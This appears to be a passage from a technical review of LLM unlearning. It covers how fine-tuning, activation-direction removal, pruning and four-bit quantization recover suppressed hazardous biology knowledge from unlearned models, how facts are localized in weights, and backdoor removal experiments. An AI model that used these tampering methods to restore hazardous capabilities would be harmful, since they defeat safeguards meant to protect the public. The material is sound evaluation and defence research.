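
Some of these successes could be guesses. If a question has 40 equally likely answers, 20 different guesses will include the right one half the time.

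The logit lens works much less well on newer unlearning methods. Łucki and colleagues found that it raised the RMU model's score on the biology questions only from 29.9% to 31.8%, even at the best layer. Other interventions on the same model recovered nearly all of the knowledge, so the small gain doesn't show that the knowledge was deeply removed.

### The same three models under five tests

The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. As before, the DPO model had ordinary refusal training rather than unlearning.

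| Test | Base model | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 66.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set samples | – | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set samples | – | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing activation directions | – | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Pruning | – | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

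RMU resisted the logit lens best but did worst on every other test. The last four tests recovered more knowledge from the RMU model than from the DPO model, which counts against the argument that unlearning protects better than refusal training.

NPO was more resistant, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deep unlearning in it. But NPO also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, compared with one for RMU, so some of its resistance may come from general damage to the model. Even so, ten retain-set samples restored two-thirds of the accuracy that NPO had removed, and 1,000 restored all of it.

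### Removing directions from the activations

If RMU's push towards one fixed vector is all that hides the knowledge, subtracting it should be enough to undo the unlearning.

Łucki and colleagues ran questions on the forbidden subject through both the unlearned and the base model and took the average difference between their activations at each layer. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction $\hat r^{(l)}$. While the unlearned model answers a question, the tester deletes the part of each activation that lies along it:

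$$h^{(l)}\leftarrow h^{(l)}-\hat r^{(l)}\big(\hat r^{(l)}\cdot h^{(l)}\big)$$

This brought the RMU model to 64.7%, level with the base model. Doing it only at layers 5, 6 and 7, which RMU had changed, recovered all the knowledge, and doing it at layer 7 alone gave 56.7%. For NPO and DPO, doing it at a single layer never gave more than about 38%, so whatever hides the knowledge in those models is spread over more of the network.

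This procedure seems unlikely to have supplied the answers, because it only removes directions, and it removes the same ones for all 1,273 questions. Łucki and colleagues used the base model to help find these directions, but they also derived directions from the unlearned model alone, by contrasting its activations on hazardous questions with those on harmless text. Removing those directions still brought RMU's score to between 52.5% and 54.6%, though its MMLU score fell by three to five points.

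A negative result from this test can mislead when the intervention breaks the model, as happened with the NPO model. Removing directions left it at 23.4% on the cybersecurity questions, which could be mistaken for successful unlearning, but its MMLU score had fallen to 25.6%, about what guessing would give.

### Pruning the weights that hide the knowledge

Pruning means setting chosen weights to zero. To choose them, Łucki and colleagues used a score called SNIP, which estimates how much the loss $\mathcal{L}$ would change if a weight $w$ were removed:

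$$S(w)=\left|\,w\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\right|$$

They computed it once on the WMDP forget set and once on MMLU, then pruned the weights that mattered for the first but not the second. In the RMU model, these were 0.9% of the weights, or over 60 million. After pruning, the model regained 70% of its lost accuracy, and its MMLU score barely changed. The NPO model regained 31% with 2.0% of its weights pruned, and the DPO model regained 62% with 2.4% pruned.

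Pruning raised the score on biology questions by 24 points, whereas deleting stored biology knowledge should have lowered it. The result rules out, for most of the pruned neurons, the paper's description of them as neurons that only contribute to storing hazardous knowledge. The pruned weights carried much of the suppression, and the knowledge was somewhere in the other 99.1%.

A score like SNIP finds the weights that most affect how a model handles a given text. In an unlearned model, the strongest influence on how it handles forbidden text may well be the unlearning, so the method can find a small, well-defined set of weights without showing where the facts are stored.

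### How relearning differs from teaching

Unlike the other interventions, relearning adds new information to the weights, so a higher score afterward is evidence of suppression only if the new data can't explain the increase.

Sometimes the training set is too small to have taught the model the answers it gains. Training the RMU model on five forget-set samples, each the abstract of a scientific paper, raised its score by 32.5 points, which is about 410 more correct answers. The NPO and DPO models were trained on multiple-choice questions instead, and practice at picking a letter could itself undo a habit of refusing, so their rows in the table aren't strictly comparable with RMU's.

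Researchers can also keep the answers out of the training data. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) requires this in its relearning tests. The ten retain-set samples also meet this condition, since the retain set is separate from the forget set by design. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes a related method by Deeb and Roger, in which the tester fine-tunes the model on some of the forgotten facts and asks about others.

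The strictest control gives a retrained model exactly the same fine-tuning. Write $T(\theta)$ for the weights after fine-tuning and $s$ for the score on the forgotten facts. The quantity of interest is then

$$s\big(T(\theta_{\text{unlearned}})\big)-s\big(T(\theta_{\text{retrained}})\big)$$

If the difference is near zero, either the fine-tuning taught the unlearned model what it now knows, or both models are guessing equally well. *When Forgotten Facts Return* makes this comparison on knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent facts as relations between vectors, rather than on language models. Łucki and colleagues had no model that had never learned the biology, so their argument relies on the fact that they used little data and that it had little to do with the questions.

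### Harmless data that restores forgotten facts

A customer who fine-tunes an unlearned model for a harmless task may accidentally restore forgotten material. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark unrelated to the BLUR-NPO method, found that fine-tuning on even filler text partly reversed unlearning, and that text closer to the forgotten subject reversed more of it.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* disputes the second finding. BLUR trained for a fixed number of epochs on sets of different sizes, so it took more training steps on some sets than on others. When the number of steps was equal and each set was judged at its best step, relevant text lost most of its advantage.

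In the paper's own experiment, the researchers made Llama-2-7B unlearn ten invented authors from TOFU, then asked for their full names, for example the name of the author born in Kuwait City on a given date. They compared fine-tuning on other questions about the same authors with fine-tuning on questions about the full names of different authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the first set restored none of the names, while the second restored them within a few updates.

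This result is striking because the first set contains the forgotten names, for example in a question about where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The second set contains none of them, and only an exact full name counted as a success, so lucky guesses are very unlikely.

All the answers follow the same pattern ("The full name of the author is ..."), and unlearning raised the loss on those stock words much more than the loss on the names. Fine-tuning on the same pattern brought the names back because it repaired the stock words. When the researchers paraphrased the forget set into varied forms before unlearning, the names stayed hidden after 50 unlearning steps, and the model also kept more of its other knowledge.

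### Rounding the weights to four bits

Developers often quantize a model before releasing it, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. In 2025 a group led by another Zhang (not the Zhang behind NPO) reported that rounding to four bits can restore forgotten text, while rounding to eight bits does not. This is an unusually clean test of suppression because rounding involves no prompt, training data or answers.

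The usual explanation, which *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) sets out, is that unlearning changes each weight very little. With $N$ bits, the gap between neighbouring values is about

$$s=\frac{\max|W|}{2^{N-1}}$$

which is 16 times larger for four bits than for eight. If the change is smaller than the gap, the old and new weights usually round to the same value, and the unlearning disappears.

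This explanation is incomplete, because some weights lie so close to a rounding boundary that even a tiny change moves them a full step. Over many weights, these enlarged changes should roughly offset the ones lost to rounding, so small changes should survive on average. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) traces much of the problem to an earlier rounding step, during unlearning itself.

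Many unlearning programs store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Near 0.02, the values it can represent are about 0.00012 apart. A typical update of 0.00001 is less than half that gap, so the program rounds the weight back to its old value at every step. In the codebases where Yuan and Yuan found severe freezing, 83% to 95% of the weights never changed. Only weights close to zero could change, and the coarser four-bit formats round those to zero or nearly zero anyway.

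They then changed only the rounding during unlearning, rounding each weight up or down at random with probabilities that preserve small updates on average. On MUSE's news articles, the score for reciting forgotten text after four-bit quantization fell from 30.2 to 0.09. That drop overstates the benefit, because the models trained with the new rounding had by then unlearned too much. In models stopped earlier, quantization raised the recitation score by 24.9 points with the old rounding and 2.1 with the new. Some leakage remained under the crudest four-bit methods.

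Other recent methods also withstand quantization. *KUDA* (2026), which works on activations, showed no consistent recovery at four or eight bits, and Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, preserved forgetting at four bits by pushing the model's outputs on the forget set further from the original outputs. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports low scores on the forget set after quantization, although one of them rose by 9.4 points. However, a method that forgets well before quantization may not do so afterward. Of the seven methods that *DurableUn* (2026) tested, gradient difference forgot best and was the most fragile under simulated four-bit rounding.

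Surviving quantization is only weak evidence that unlearning erased the knowledge. The change to the weights must be large enough to persist after rounding, but a change that large could mask the knowledge without erasing it.

### Does fine-tuning set a ceiling on what prompts can recover?

Prompt tests give only a lower limit on what a user might extract. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, propose using fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of the upper limit. They made 64 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B, eight with each of eight methods, and added a published TAR model. They then tested all 65 against five kinds of prompt attack and six attacks on weights or activations. The table shows the best version for some of the methods. Representation rerouting diverts activations on forbidden text. MT-Bench measures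 the quality of longer written answers.

| Model | WMDP biology, no attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or activations | MT-Bench (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

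Fine-tuning used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Only TAR resisted fine-tuning, and the TAR model could barely write a fluent answer.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It did at least as well on 60 of the 65 when compared with separate prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept from most of the team.

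This pattern comes from one set of experiments and is not guaranteed to hold elsewhere. All the models descend from one base model, and eight versions from the same method are far from independent. The prompt attacks were also fairly weak. Each used a single turn and one prompt for all the questions, and none got RMU above 34%, whereas enhanced GCG reached 53.9% on a different RMU model. Still, the pattern also held for all three models that Łucki and colleagues tested, where fine-tuning beat enhanced GCG.

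Rybak and colleagues conclude, apparently to the contrary, that relearning doesn't reliably rank unlearning methods by how much a prompt can extract. They fine-tuned an NPO model and a SimNPO model on some of the forgotten WMDP material for 1,000 steps, and the two recovered along similar curves. Yet their REBEL prompting attack succeeded on 60% of questions with NPO and 33% with SimNPO.

Both findings can be true, because two models may hold the same amount of hidden knowledge, and so have the same ceiling, while prompts recover much less of it from one than from the other. The results from Che and colleagues fit this explanation. The attacks that best tracked the success of prompt attacks were milder ones, such as pruning or fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, and not the strong fine-tuning that set the ceiling. REBEL's evidence is thin, though, because it compares only two methods,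 relies on the shape of their curves, and uses a success rate that hints and lucky rewrites can inflate.

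## Attribution and intervention experiments on where knowledge is stored

The pruning experiment by Łucki and colleagues showed that the weights that most influence how a model handles a text need not be the ones that store the knowledge. Researchers have tried several other ways of finding where a fact is stored, mostly on models that have not undergone unlearning. If one of these methods worked, a developer could change only the weights that hold a fact.

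Most of these methods look at one of two parts of a model's layers. The attention part consists of units called heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The feed-forward part, or MLP, processes each token separately. Many researchers believe that the MLPs hold most of the facts, because an MLP's output is a weighted sum:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i\,v_i$$

The *value vectors* $v_i$ are fixed weights, while $m_i$, the activation of neuron $i$, depends on the input. On this view, a prompt about the Space Needle activates certain neurons, and their value vectors make the model more likely to output "Seattle".

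### Causal tracing

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the output of every layer at every token. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Corrupt the input by adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
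3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but restore one saved output, at token $t$ and layer $l$, and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Record how far the probability recovers, and repeat for every token and layer.

With $s$ for the subject, $r$ for the rest of the prompt, $o$ for the right answer and $v_{(t,l)}$ for the restored output, the tracing effect is

$$p_\theta(o\mid s_{\text{noise}},r,v_{(t,l)})-p_\theta(o\mid s_{\text{noise}},r)$$

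In practice, researchers restore the outputs of several neighbouring layers at once (five in Hase and colleagues' main tests). A large effect means the restored outputs carried enough information to bring the answer back. It doesn't show which weights produced that information, since each layer builds on the output of earlier layers.

### Scores for weights and neurons

Tracing requires a separate run for every position, which would be hopeless for billions of individual weights. Gradients give a score for all of them in one pass. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, score each component $c$ of layer $l$, such as one matrix of one attention head, by its largest gradient:

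$$S(l,c)=\max_d\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_{l,c,d}}\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on a passage and $d$ indexes the component's weights. A high score means that the loss is sensitive to small changes in at least one of these weights.

For neurons, the simplest score is the size of a neuron's contribution to the MLP's output, averaged over the $T$ tokens of the answer:

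$$A(i)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|m_{i,t}|\,\|v_i\|$$

A neuron can score highly here without affecting the answer, for example if it responds to all text. Integrated gradients deals with this by raising the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in small steps and adding up the gradient of the answer at each step. Another method, Hard Concrete, trains a mask that switches neurons off, with a penalty that controls how many neurons it selects.

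The usual check is to switch off the top-scoring neurons and see whether the model can still recite the text. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a common form of this check, which removes the same proportion of neurons from every layer. The removed neurons are therefore spread evenly over the network even if the memory is concentrated in two or three layers.

### Tracing the components that look a fact up

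Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, start from a theory that early MLPs look up facts about a subject and add them to its activations, and that later heads and MLPs extract the relevant fact and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing only measures effects on the final output, so they expected it to identify mainly components in the extraction stage. If unlearning changes only those components, the model still looks up the fact, and an attacker could find another way to extract it.

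They located the lookup stage in two ways. For athletes and their sports, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the sport from the activations after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they chose the MLPs in those layers.

Probes need a small set of possible answers, which general facts don't have, so Guo and colleagues used *path patching* for these facts. This method corrupts the connection between two components and leaves other connections intact. They first found the components that affected the answer directly and labelled these the extraction stage. Then they looked for MLPs that affected the answer through the extraction stage and counted those as lookup.

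### Where tracing points and where edits work

Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing can tell an editor where to work. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, completes correctly, and measured the tracing effect for each fact at each layer. They then used ROME, an editing method from Meng's group that changes one MLP matrix, to replace the true answer with a false one, such as moving the Autonomous University of Madrid to Sweden. Their rewrite score is the increase in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase:

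$$\frac{p_{\theta^*}(o_{\text{false}}\mid s,r)-p_\theta(o_{\text{false}}\mid s,r)}{1-p_\theta(o_{\text{false}}\mid s,r)}$$

where $\theta^*$ are the edited weights.

For many facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing layer 6 gave an average rewrite score of 99%. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score at layer 6 was −0.13, so facts with a larger tracing effect there were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite. The correlation was close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

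These figures are weaker evidence against tracing than they appear. ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. Hase and colleagues' further tests are better evidence because the scores varied more. These tests covered four other editing tasks, including erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer, which is close to unlearning. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance across these tasks and four editing methods. Tracing results never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points.

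Tracing helped most in a task called fact forcing, where the edit has to make the model give the right answer to the same noised prompt that tracing uses. Even there, always editing the same early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

### Why different changes can have the same effect

Suppose that an MLP matrix $W$ receives the input $k$ when the model reads about the Space Needle, and an editor wants to change its output by $\delta$. One suitable change is

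$$\Delta W=\frac{\delta k^\top}{\|k\|^2},\qquad\text{since}\qquad\Delta W\,k=\delta$$

If one edit to the weight matrix $W$ produces the desired output for an input $k$, adding any matrix $N$ with $Nk=0$ gives another edit that produces the same output. If $W$ has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the editor has a million weights to adjust and only 1,000 equations to satisfy, one for each output.

There is similar freedom across layers, because each one adds its output to a running total. With $a_l$ and $m_l$ for the attention and MLP outputs of layer $l$, the final activation is

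$$h^{(L)}=h^{(0)}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(a_l+m_l)$$

An editor can remove one layer's contribution towards "Seattle" or strengthen another layer's contribution towards a different city. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this would be surprising, because later layers depend heavily on the output of earlier ones and randomly reordering a model's layers breaks it.

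An editing method can change a fact where it is stored or override it from another layer. The difference is very important for unlearning, though it hardly matters when correcting an outdated fact, because an overridden fact stays in the model and a different prompt might recover it.

### Earlier studies of memorized examples

Research on memorized training examples had already produced mixed evidence on whether a network stores a memory in one small part of itself. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues studied image classifiers, not language models. They gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, which a network can learn only by memorizing them. Many researchers believed that such memories were stored in the last few layers.

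Maini and colleagues took image-classifying networks that had memorized some wrong labels, reset one layer at a time, and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, a network still gave nearly all the wrong labels it had memorized, so that layer wasn't needed to produce them. But switching off about five neurons, scattered over several layers, was often enough to change a memorized prediction. Changing a correct prediction on an ordinary image took more neurons. This may mean that a few neurons hold each memory, or only that memorized predictions are more fragile.

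In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) switched off the neurons that several methods had located for a memorized passage. This often impaired the model's memory of other passages too, according to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025). Such shared neurons are a problem for unlearning, because deleting them to remove one passage also damages the model's memory of text that the developer wanted to keep.

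Stoehr and colleagues compared 442 passages that GPT-Neo 125M could continue word for word for 50 tokens with 12,422 that it could not continue for more than ten. Gradients were larger overall for the passages it had not memorized, but memorized passages had relatively strong gradients in the lower layers. One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, apparently by mistake. One attention head in layer 1 stood out, and it mostly attended to rare words. But memorization was also spread over many layers and components, and the model is very small by current standards.

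The parts of the network that researchers examine also limit what they can find. *Guess or Recall?* (2025), a later study of memorized text, analyses only attention weights, while most work on facts examines only MLPs. Neither approach can detect knowledge stored in the part it leaves out.

### Choosing weights against picking them at random

Several unlearning methods rely on locating knowledge first. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested whether this helps. (This is not the Lee behind MUSE.) They used TOFU with 10% of the data as the forget set, on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. They scored the MLP value vectors in three ways, then let NPO change only the top 10%:

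- The activation score is the neuron score given above.
- MemFlex selects value vectors whose gradient on the forget set is large and doesn't point in nearly the same direction as the gradient on the retain set.
- WAGLE multiplies each weight by its forget-set gradient and subtracts a penalty for interference with the retain set.

Unlearning methods can be hard to compare because one may forget more while another retains more. Lee and colleagues therefore varied how far each model had unlearned. They mixed the weights from before unlearning, $\theta_o$, with those from after, $\theta$, as $(1-\alpha)\theta_o+\alpha\theta$, and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05.

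At each step, they measured *extraction strength*. If $k$ is the smallest number of tokens of the answer $y$ that the model needs to see before it completes the rest correctly, then

$$\text{ES}=1-\frac{k}{|y|}$$

A model that needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to produce the rest has an extraction strength of 0.75. Good unlearning gives a low value on the forget set and a high one on the retain set. *AUES* is the area under the curve that plots retention against forgetting over all mixtures. *MU95* is TOFU's forget quality, on a logarithmic scale, when the model's general usefulness has fallen to 95% of its original level. Higher values of AUES and MU95 are better.

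Random selection did better than all three methods. On Llama, picking 10% of the value vectors at random gave an AUES of 0.529 and an MU95 of −14.87, while the best results from the three methods were 0.525 and −15.97. On OLMo, its lead was larger in AUES (0.582 against 0.542) and smaller in MU95 (−14.13 against −14.44). In follow-up tests with fewer vectors or with RMU, WAGLE had a slightly higher AUES than random selection but a lower MU95.

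*Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on data derived from TOFU. The paper compares a new method for choosing which weights to update with ten others, including random selection. Random selection beat seven of the other nine under both NPO and SimNPO, and came within 0.007 of the new method on the paper's combined measure of forgetting and damage.

### When the right location is known

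These failures might only mean that current methods look in the wrong place. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues controlled where the model learned the forget set:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set only, using all its weights. This is the retrained model.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random as the target region and trained the model on the forget set, changing only that region.
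3. They made copies of this model unlearn the forget set. One copy could change only the target region, and the other only a different 10% of the value vectors.

The table shows results for Llama, averaged over five random seeds. WGA is a version of gradient ascent that gives more weight to tokens the model predicts confidently.

| Method | AUES, other region | AUES, target region | MU95, other region | MU95, target region |
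|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | −10.33 | −10.00 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | −9.45 | −8.56 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | −13.26 | −13.60 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | −13.75 | −13.64 |

Knowing the right region made almost no difference. None of the 16 comparisons across the two models and two measures was statistically significant (all p ≥ 0.31). The AUES differences are small enough to make a large benefit unlikely. MU95 varied more between seeds, so it is weaker evidence.

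All these losses measure only the model's final outputs, so training with them may have made poor use of the right location. Lee and colleagues therefore also directly trained the MLP outputs at each layer to match those of the retrained model. Changing the other region reproduced those MLP outputs about as well as changing the target region. They conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on one fixed set of parameters.

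This conclusion holds for the behaviour they measured, but none of the models in the table unlearned very well. On a base-10 log scale, the usual pass mark for forget quality is about −1.3, and the best result was −8.56. A method that came closer to the retrained model might benefit more from knowing where the knowledge is stored.

A more basic problem with equating the two regions is that when only the other region changes, the weights that learned the forget set stay exactly as they were. Restoring the other region to its earlier values would recover all the knowledge. The experiment therefore shows that a model can look equally unlearned whether or not an update has changed the weights that hold the knowledge. Extraction strength and forget quality can't distinguish these cases, because neither involves rewording the questions or relearning.

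### Evidence that the location matters

Guo and colleagues used rewording and relearning, and their results favour careful localization. In one experiment, they made models unlearn the sport of every basketball player while retaining the sports of other athletes. They then asked about the same players in a multiple-choice format that they had not used for unlearning.

| Weights changed | Right answers, original format | Right answers, multiple choice | MMLU |
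|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |

Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing. The first four rows look equally good in the original format, but the multiple-choice test separates them clearly. The fact-lookup model does best without losing general ability.

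Most of the difference comes from the two tracing methods doing badly. Changing all the weights, with no localization, lowered the multiple-choice score to 19.6%, so fact lookup improved on the simplest alternative by less than nine points. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports, so the models may have learned to avoid the answer "basketball", which is easier than forgetting who plays it.

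For the relearning test, Guo and colleagues used a different task, training models to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 chosen athletes. They then retrained each model on the true sports of half these athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited at locations found by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the original answers, compared with about 20% for models given fact-lookup edits. This result supports avoiding causal tracing more than it supports any particular location, because the appendix describes edits to all weights, to all MLPs and to random components as competitive with fact lookup on this test.

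The other relearning tests were uninformative. When the models had learned to answer "golf" for every athlete in one sport, retraining them on half of those athletes restored the correct answers for the other half, regardless of which weights the edit had changed, because a model can generalize from one basketball player to another. In the tests on general facts, no edited model regained more than 7%.

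In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) report removing memorized text precisely. They built TinyMem, a collection of small GPT-2-style models, and planted two kinds of unwanted sequence in the training data: "noise" sequences, which contain small random changes, and "backdoor" sequences, which contain a trigger after which one token repeats until the end.

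Their best method, BalancedSubnet, trains a mask to find weights that a model needs for reciting the planted sequences but not for other text, then sets those weights to zero. In a four-layer language model, it cut recitation of noise sequences from 13% to zero and barely changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text (57.2 after removal, 56.9 before). Many simpler methods managed this too. Backdoors were much harder:

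| Method | Backdoors recited | Perplexity (lower is better) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 63.2 | – |
| Hard Concrete | 100% | 63.0 | 1.6 |
| Subnet (no protection for other text) | 97% | 109.8 | 0.2 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0% | 71.9 | 918 |
| Fine-tuning on the clean data | 0% | 57.6 | 3,649 |

Of the methods that locate weights, only BalancedSubnet removed the backdoors. But ordinary fine-tuning also removed them and left the model better at predicting text, so the benefit of localization here was speed.

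The measure is also narrow, because a sequence counts as memorized only if the model completes it exactly under greedy decoding. If zeroing a few weights makes the model get one token wrong, the sequence counts as removed, even if most of it would come back under sampling or after brief retraining.

### Task, method or measure

The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement. Guo and colleagues' tracing-based edits would have appeared successful if they had been tested only on the original questions, and Lee and colleagues' tests stay close to those questions. None of these studies compared a model that had unlearned in the known region with one that had unlearned elsewhere to see how well each resisted rewording and relearning. That comparison would directly test whether location matters for recovery.

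The studies also define location differently. Guo and colleagues compared whole layers and stages of processing. Lee and colleagues drew both regions at random from the entire model, so each should contain about a tenth of the vectors in every layer. Their experiment therefore can't show whether some layers are better places to unlearn than others. The choice of layer could well matter while the choice of neurons within a layer doesn't. Hase and colleagues' results would fit this, since the layer edited predicted edit success far better than tracing did.

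Results also depend on the task, even within one study. When Guo and colleagues replaced the sport of individual athletes, fact-lookup edits carried over to multiple choice much better than the other edits did. Most ways of choosing which weights to edit did about equally well when they replaced one sport with golf for every player. Naming one of three sports is also much simpler than answering TOFU's questions in full sentences.

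The best weights to change also depend on the loss function. Qian and colleagues' method chose groups of weights by the predicted effect of the actual update. With the same budget, the sets it chose for NPO and SimNPO had a Jaccard overlap of 0.143, so they shared only about a quarter of their members. If the fact is stored in one location, at least one of these sets must lie largely outside it.

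Qian and colleagues also planted facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in its main weights or in a small set of add-on weights (LoRA). Their locator identified where a fact was very accurately, but the location it identified was the better place to unlearn the fact in only 17 of 36 cases. Changing the add-on weights worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, wherever they were stored. If half the facts were in each place, as the paired design suggests, the agreement had to be close to half, so the low agreement is weaker evidence about storage than it appears.

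### Circular tests

Nobody knows in advance where an ordinary model stores a fact, so researchers often judge one method of locating it by another. The two methods can agree because they share an assumption.

Stoehr and colleagues used unlearning to check their gradient scores. They computed the gradient of an unlearning objective, selected the 0.1% of weights where it was largest, and trained only those weights for ten steps. This worked at least as well as changing all the weights, whereas changing a random 0.1% failed. They treat this as confirming that the scores had found the right location.

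But the gradient already measures how quickly a weight changes the objective. If each weight $\theta_i$ in a chosen set $M$ moves by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the helpful direction, as it roughly does in the first step of the optimizer they used, the objective changes by

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx-\varepsilon\sum_{i\in M}\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

For a set of a given size, this is largest when $M$ contains the weights with the largest gradients. The selected weights were therefore bound to outperform random ones at the start, regardless of what they stored. The experiment shows that a very small change is enough to stop the recitation, but not that the passage was stored in those weights.

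Guo and colleagues' evidence from probes has a similar flaw. For the athletes, they chose the layers where probes began to detect the sport, then used probes to show that editing those layers had changed what the early activations contained. An edit that only touches later layers can't affect earlier activations, so a probe there is bound to find the original answer. They also argue that tracing-based edits change the extraction stage more than the lookup stage. They acknowledge that this comparison can't be used to evaluate fact lookup, which by definition touches only lookup weights, but even causal tracing edits only slightly more of the weights in the extraction MLPs (0.15%) than in the lookup MLPs (0.13%). The multiple-choice and relearning results don't have these problems, because they depend on the model's answers.

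A successful edit is also weak evidence of location because edits in many other places may succeed as well. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2024) examined a method for making a model more truthful by shifting the activations of 16 attention heads. Researchers had chosen these heads because probes could detect truthfulness from their activations. When the shift was optimized, editing randomly chosen heads worked as well as aligning the full model.

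Editing 16 heads might give enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them worked just as well alone, and probes did poorly on all five. Because any one of these five heads works, success with one of them can't show that truthfulness is located there.

An experimenter can avoid circular reasoning about where knowledge is stored by choosing the location before anyone looks for it. Lee and colleagues did this, and the benchmark *LACUNA* (2026) does it to measure how precisely unlearning methods target that location.

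## Experiments in which the storage location is fixed in advance

An experimenter can decide where a model stores a fact by controlling which weights the text about it may change. In ordinary training, an example can change almost any weight. With *gradient masking*, the training program computes the gradient as usual but sets it to zero outside a chosen set of weights. In its simplest form, an example from group $g$ changes weight $\theta_i$ as follows:

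$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta\,m_i^{(g)}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_i}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $m_i^{(g)}$ is 1 for the weights chosen for that group and 0 for all others. Every weight still contributes to the model's output, but only the chosen weights can store what the model learns from the example.

Fixing the storage location in advance lets researchers test unlearning methods against a known location. Developers can also use gradient masking to confine unwanted knowledge to known weights during training and delete those weights afterward.

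### Planting profiles in chosen weights

*LACUNA*, released in July 2026, uses gradient masking to plant the personal details of 1,200 invented people in two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers divided the profiles into six groups and gave each group its own 5% of the eligible weights, picked individually at random. The eligible weights exclude the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers. The training data also included ordinary text, which could change any weight. Three groups form the forget set and three form the retain set, so an unlearning method should target the 15% of eligible weights assigned to the forget set.

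The tests cover email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. For each field, the researchers selected 200 people whose details the model could recall, half to forget and half to retain. Within each test, the forget and retain questions concern different fields, because some methods did badly when both concerned the same one. This makes the test easier, because a method could score well by making the model bad at all questions about email addresses, whoever they belong to.

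To measure precision, the researchers give each weight a score $s$ for how strongly unlearning changed it. If $i$ is a randomly chosen target weight and $j$ a randomly chosen non-target weight, the precision is

$$\text{AUC}=P(s_i>s_j)+\tfrac12P(s_i=s_j)$$

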